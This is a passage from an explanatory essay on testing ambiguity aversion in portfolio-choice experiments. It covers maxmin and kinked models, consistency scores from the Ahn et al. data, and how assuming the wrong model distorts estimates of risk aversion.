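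They also proved that some data can't reveal whether a person is averse to ambiguity. Suppose that a person's ranking of portfolios doesn't change when every payoff rises by the same amount, or when all payoffs double. If any such ranking fits the choices, then a risk-neutral maxmin person could have made them too. To construct that person, the observer rescales the prices in each budget to add up to 1 and treats each list of prices as a prior. People choosing from straight budget lines never pick portfolios where their indifference curves bow outward from the origin, so their choices don't show whether the curves have such parts.

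### Exact tests and near misses

Chambers and colleagues applied their two-state test to an experiment by John Hey and Noemi Pace, in which 129 people each made 76 decisions. In each decision, they divided 50 tokens between two events that depended on the colour of a ball from a bingo blower. The value of a token varied between decisions. The researchers split the decisions into six groups of 9 to 15, according to the events involved. In each group, maxmin fitted between 3 and 8 per cent of people. Expected utility can't have fitted more, because it is the special case of maxmin with a single prior.

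Chambers and colleagues conclude that the data are inconsistent with maxmin, though they call the finding preliminary. I don't think this is much evidence about whether maxmin is a useful approximation, because the test counts even a small contradiction as a failure. The pass rate was highest in the group with 9 decisions and lowest in the group with 15, as one would expect if people occasionally make mistakes.

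Other researchers have tested more models or made the tests easier to compute. In *Ambiguity revealed*, a 2013 working paper, Bayer, Bose and colleagues derived conditions for variational preferences and the smooth model, with maxmin and multiplier preferences as special cases, and applied them to a portfolio experiment. Their conditions are nonlinear inequalities, which they check by searching a grid of possible values. Chambers and colleagues object that a failed search is inconclusive, because a finer grid might contain a solution. Demuynck and Staner (2024) developed a test for ambiguity-averse Choquet expected utility that remains fast with many observations, provided there aren't too many states. They used it on two existing datasets to compare the model's fit with that of subjective expected utility.

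Matthew Polisson, John Quah and Ludovic Renou (2020) removed the assumption that people are risk-averse. Their method lists every payoff the person ever chose, along with zero, and looks for a utility value for each. It compares each chosen portfolio with every affordable portfolio that uses only payoffs from the list. For expected utility with known probabilities, each comparison is a linear inequality, so a computer can quickly check whether any increasing utility function satisfies them all. A test that assumes risk aversion might reject people who put everything into the cheapest security only because they like risk.

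### Why maxmin predicts a kink

Dembo and colleagues give a three-state example in which only state 2 has a known probability, 1/3. A maxmin investor with 120 tokens faces prices of 1, 1.25 and 4 and buys 20, 32 and 15 units of the three securities. No single prior could explain these purchases, as can be proved by swapping the amounts bought.

Exchanging the first two amounts gives a portfolio of 32, 20 and 15, which costs only 117. If state 1 were at least as likely as state 2, this portfolio would offer at least as good a chance of the high payoff, and the investor could use the spare 3 tokens to improve it further. A single prior must therefore give state 1 a probability below 1/3. By the same swap in the second budget, it must also give state 3 a probability below 1/3. No single prior can do both, because the probabilities of states 1 and 3 must add up to the remaining 2/3.

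A maxmin investor also tends to buy equal amounts for the two ambiguous states, as this example shows when only the third price varies:

| Price of security 3 | Purchases with a single prior of 1/3 for each state | Purchases of the maxmin investor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 32, 40 | 40, 32, 40 |
| 2 | 40, 32, 20 | 26.7, 32, 26.7 |
| 3 | 40, 32, 13.3 | 20, 32, 20 |
| 4 | 40, 32, 10 | 20, 32, 15 |

When the payoffs in states 1 and 3 are equal, it doesn't matter how the 2/3 probability is divided between them. When one payoff is lower, the investor gives that state a probability of 1/2 and the other 1/6. This jump in the weights puts a kink in the indifference curves where the payoffs are equal, so the investor chooses unequal payoffs only when one price is more than three times the other. An investor who follows the smooth model brings the two payoffs closer together but makes them exactly equal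 only at particular prices.

### Fifty budgets and 154 people

David Ahn and co-authors (2014) ran an experiment with these three states and 154 people. Each person made 50 choices on a three-dimensional graph, at prices the computer drew at random, and was paid for one of those choices, selected at random. Dembo and colleagues report that this way of paying roughly halved measured ambiguity aversion in an Ellsberg experiment by Baillon, Halevy and Li. It was probably less of a problem in Ahn's experiment, because people saw one budget at a time and couldn't plan a hedge across budgets they hadn't seen.

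Ahn and co-authors fitted a kinked model and a smooth model to each person's choices, using exponential utility. They couldn't reject subjective expected utility for a majority of people. Most of the others showed statistically significant ambiguity aversion or ambiguity seeking, or pessimism or optimism that also extended to the state with a known probability.

A fitted formula produces an estimate of ambiguity aversion even for someone whose choices no utility function fits. Dembo and colleagues therefore reanalysed the data with consistency scores for five classes of utility function:

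- *any utility function* that rises with the payoffs;
- *multiple priors*, which treats states 1 and 3 alike and respects their joint probability of 2/3, but lets the split vary from choice to choice;
- *uniform prior*, which treats all three states alike but need not be expected utility;
- *expected utility* with a uniform prior;
- *the kinked model*, which gives a fixed share of the 2/3 to whichever ambiguous state pays less, combined with any utility function for money.

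In the kinked model, a share of one half corresponds to expected utility, and a higher share means ambiguity aversion. The maxmin investor above has a share of three quarters.

The scores of four participants show how the measures work:

| Typical behaviour | Any utility function | Multiple priors | Kinked model | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spends the same on each security | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
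| Nearly equal payoffs in states 1 and 3, but not in state 2 | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.852 | 0.660 |
| Payoffs in states 1 and 3 close but unequal | 0.981 | 0.952 | 0.871 | 0.801 |
| Often equal payoffs in two states, including state 2 | 0.934 | 0.848 | 0.848 | 0.750 |

Expected utility with a logarithmic function fits the first person's choices almost perfectly. The second person hedges against ambiguity, and the kinked model captures most of what expected utility misses. Another participant, who isn't in the table, almost always chose equal payoffs in all three states. Equal payoffs remove both risk and ambiguity, so an observer can tell that this person is extremely cautious, but not whether ambiguity is part of the reason.

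Only 20 of the 154 people were perfectly consistent with any utility function, and none was perfectly consistent with expected utility. Many came close, as the percentages of people above three thresholds show:

| Class | Above 0.85 | Above 0.90 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple priors | 83.1 | 68.2 | 38.3 |
| Uniform prior | 66.2 | 44.8 | 22.1 |
| Kinked model | 70.8 | 39.6 | 15.6 |
| Expected utility | 53.9 | 28.6 | 14.3 |

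The kinked model scored higher than the uniform prior for 42.9 per cent of people and lower for 44.8 per cent, with ties for the rest. The 44.8 per cent act more as if they hold a single belief, but this does not mean they maximize expected utility, because they may combine probabilities and payoffs in some other way. The comparison counts any difference in scores, however small. For just over half of people, the better of the two models reduced the apparent waste by more than 2.5 per cent of the budget compared with expected utility.

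Average ambiguity aversion was mild. In the best-fitting kinked model, the worse-paying state's share was mostly between 0.45 and 0.60, with a median slightly above one half. A maxmin person with a share of 0.60 acts as if each ambiguous state has a probability between 0.27 and 0.40, although the instructions allow anything from 0 to 0.67. A share close to 1, which means guarding against the worst possible split, gave one of the poorest average fits. Where several shares fitted a person equally well, Dembo and colleagues picked the one closest to one half, so the estimates may slightly understate how far people depart from expected utility.

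### Comparing ambiguity with known probabilities

Not knowing the probabilities didn't make people noticeably less consistent. In an otherwise identical experiment, Dembo and colleagues told 168 people that all three states had probability 1/3. The median person's inconsistency cost 3.2 per cent of the budget, compared with 3.6 per cent in the ambiguous version. The expected-utility scores in the two experiments were also statistically indistinguishable.

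Dembo and colleagues argue that the difference between known probabilities and ambiguity lies in how much other models can improve on expected utility. When people knew the probabilities, models that respect those probabilities could improve on it only slightly. Under ambiguity, the multiple-priors class improved on it substantially. For 80 of the 154 people, the gain was larger than the inconsistency that remained.

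Multiple priors may fit better partly because they are a broader, more flexible class. To check, the researchers simulated people who chose at random but had the same uniform-prior scores as the real participants. Multiple priors improved the fit more for the real people than for the simulated ones. The researchers also tried other single priors, and on average none fitted much better than the uniform one. A mistaken single belief therefore doesn't explain the result, though Singh and colleagues left that possibility open for their drivers.

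I find it harder to explain why the uniform-prior scores were no lower under ambiguity than when people knew the probabilities. If ambiguity aversion had led many people to depart from a uniform prior, these scores should have been lower. The effect may have been too small to detect, since the average aversion was mild and the two experiments used different people. But some of the improvement from multiple priors might also appear among people who face no ambiguity. One could test this by computing the multiple-priors score for the experiment with known probabilities, treating two of the three states as if they were ambiguous. Dembo and colleagues don't report this check.

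Better evidence for ambiguity aversion is that people tended to choose similar payoffs for the two states with unknown probabilities, but did so less often for one of those states and the state with a known probability. A general liking for equal payoffs would not produce that difference.

### What the choices reveal about utility

Assuming the wrong model can badly distort the utility function that an observer infers. Suppose an observer sees the maxmin investor buy 20, 32 and 15 at prices of 1, 1.25 and 4, and assumes a uniform prior and constant relative risk aversion $\gamma$. Comparing states 1 and 3 gives

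$$\left(\frac{20}{15}\right)^{\gamma} = 4, \qquad \gamma \approx 4.8$$

The investor's utility is logarithmic, so the true value of $\gamma$ is 1. The observer has mistaken caution about the unknown split for risk aversion. Comparing states 1 and 2 in the same portfolio gives $\gamma \approx -0.5$, which would mean that the investor seeks risk. An observer who saw only states 1 and 3 could not have told from this budget that the model was wrong.

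The kinked model avoids this error, and its test can find utility values for the observed payoffs without assuming a formula. But a range of values usually fits a finite set of choices equally well, and the choices provide little information about payoffs that the person never chose. A share above one half doesn't identify the set of priors either, since alpha-maxmin could produce the same choices. Dembo and colleagues didn't test the smooth model separately, because the conditions are nonlinear in the unknown utilities, so they know only that it can't score higher than the multiple-priors class.

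For nearly a third of the people, even that class scored 0.90 or lower. Everyone who wasn't perfectly consistent contradicted themselves at least once between just two budgets, as in the example with 20 and 40. Dembo and colleagues interpret these reversals as a sign that people lack a complete ranking of the portfolios, though carelessness could also cause them. If the ranking is incomplete, no single utility function describes what the person wants, and an estimate of their utility can look precise only because the model requires such a function.
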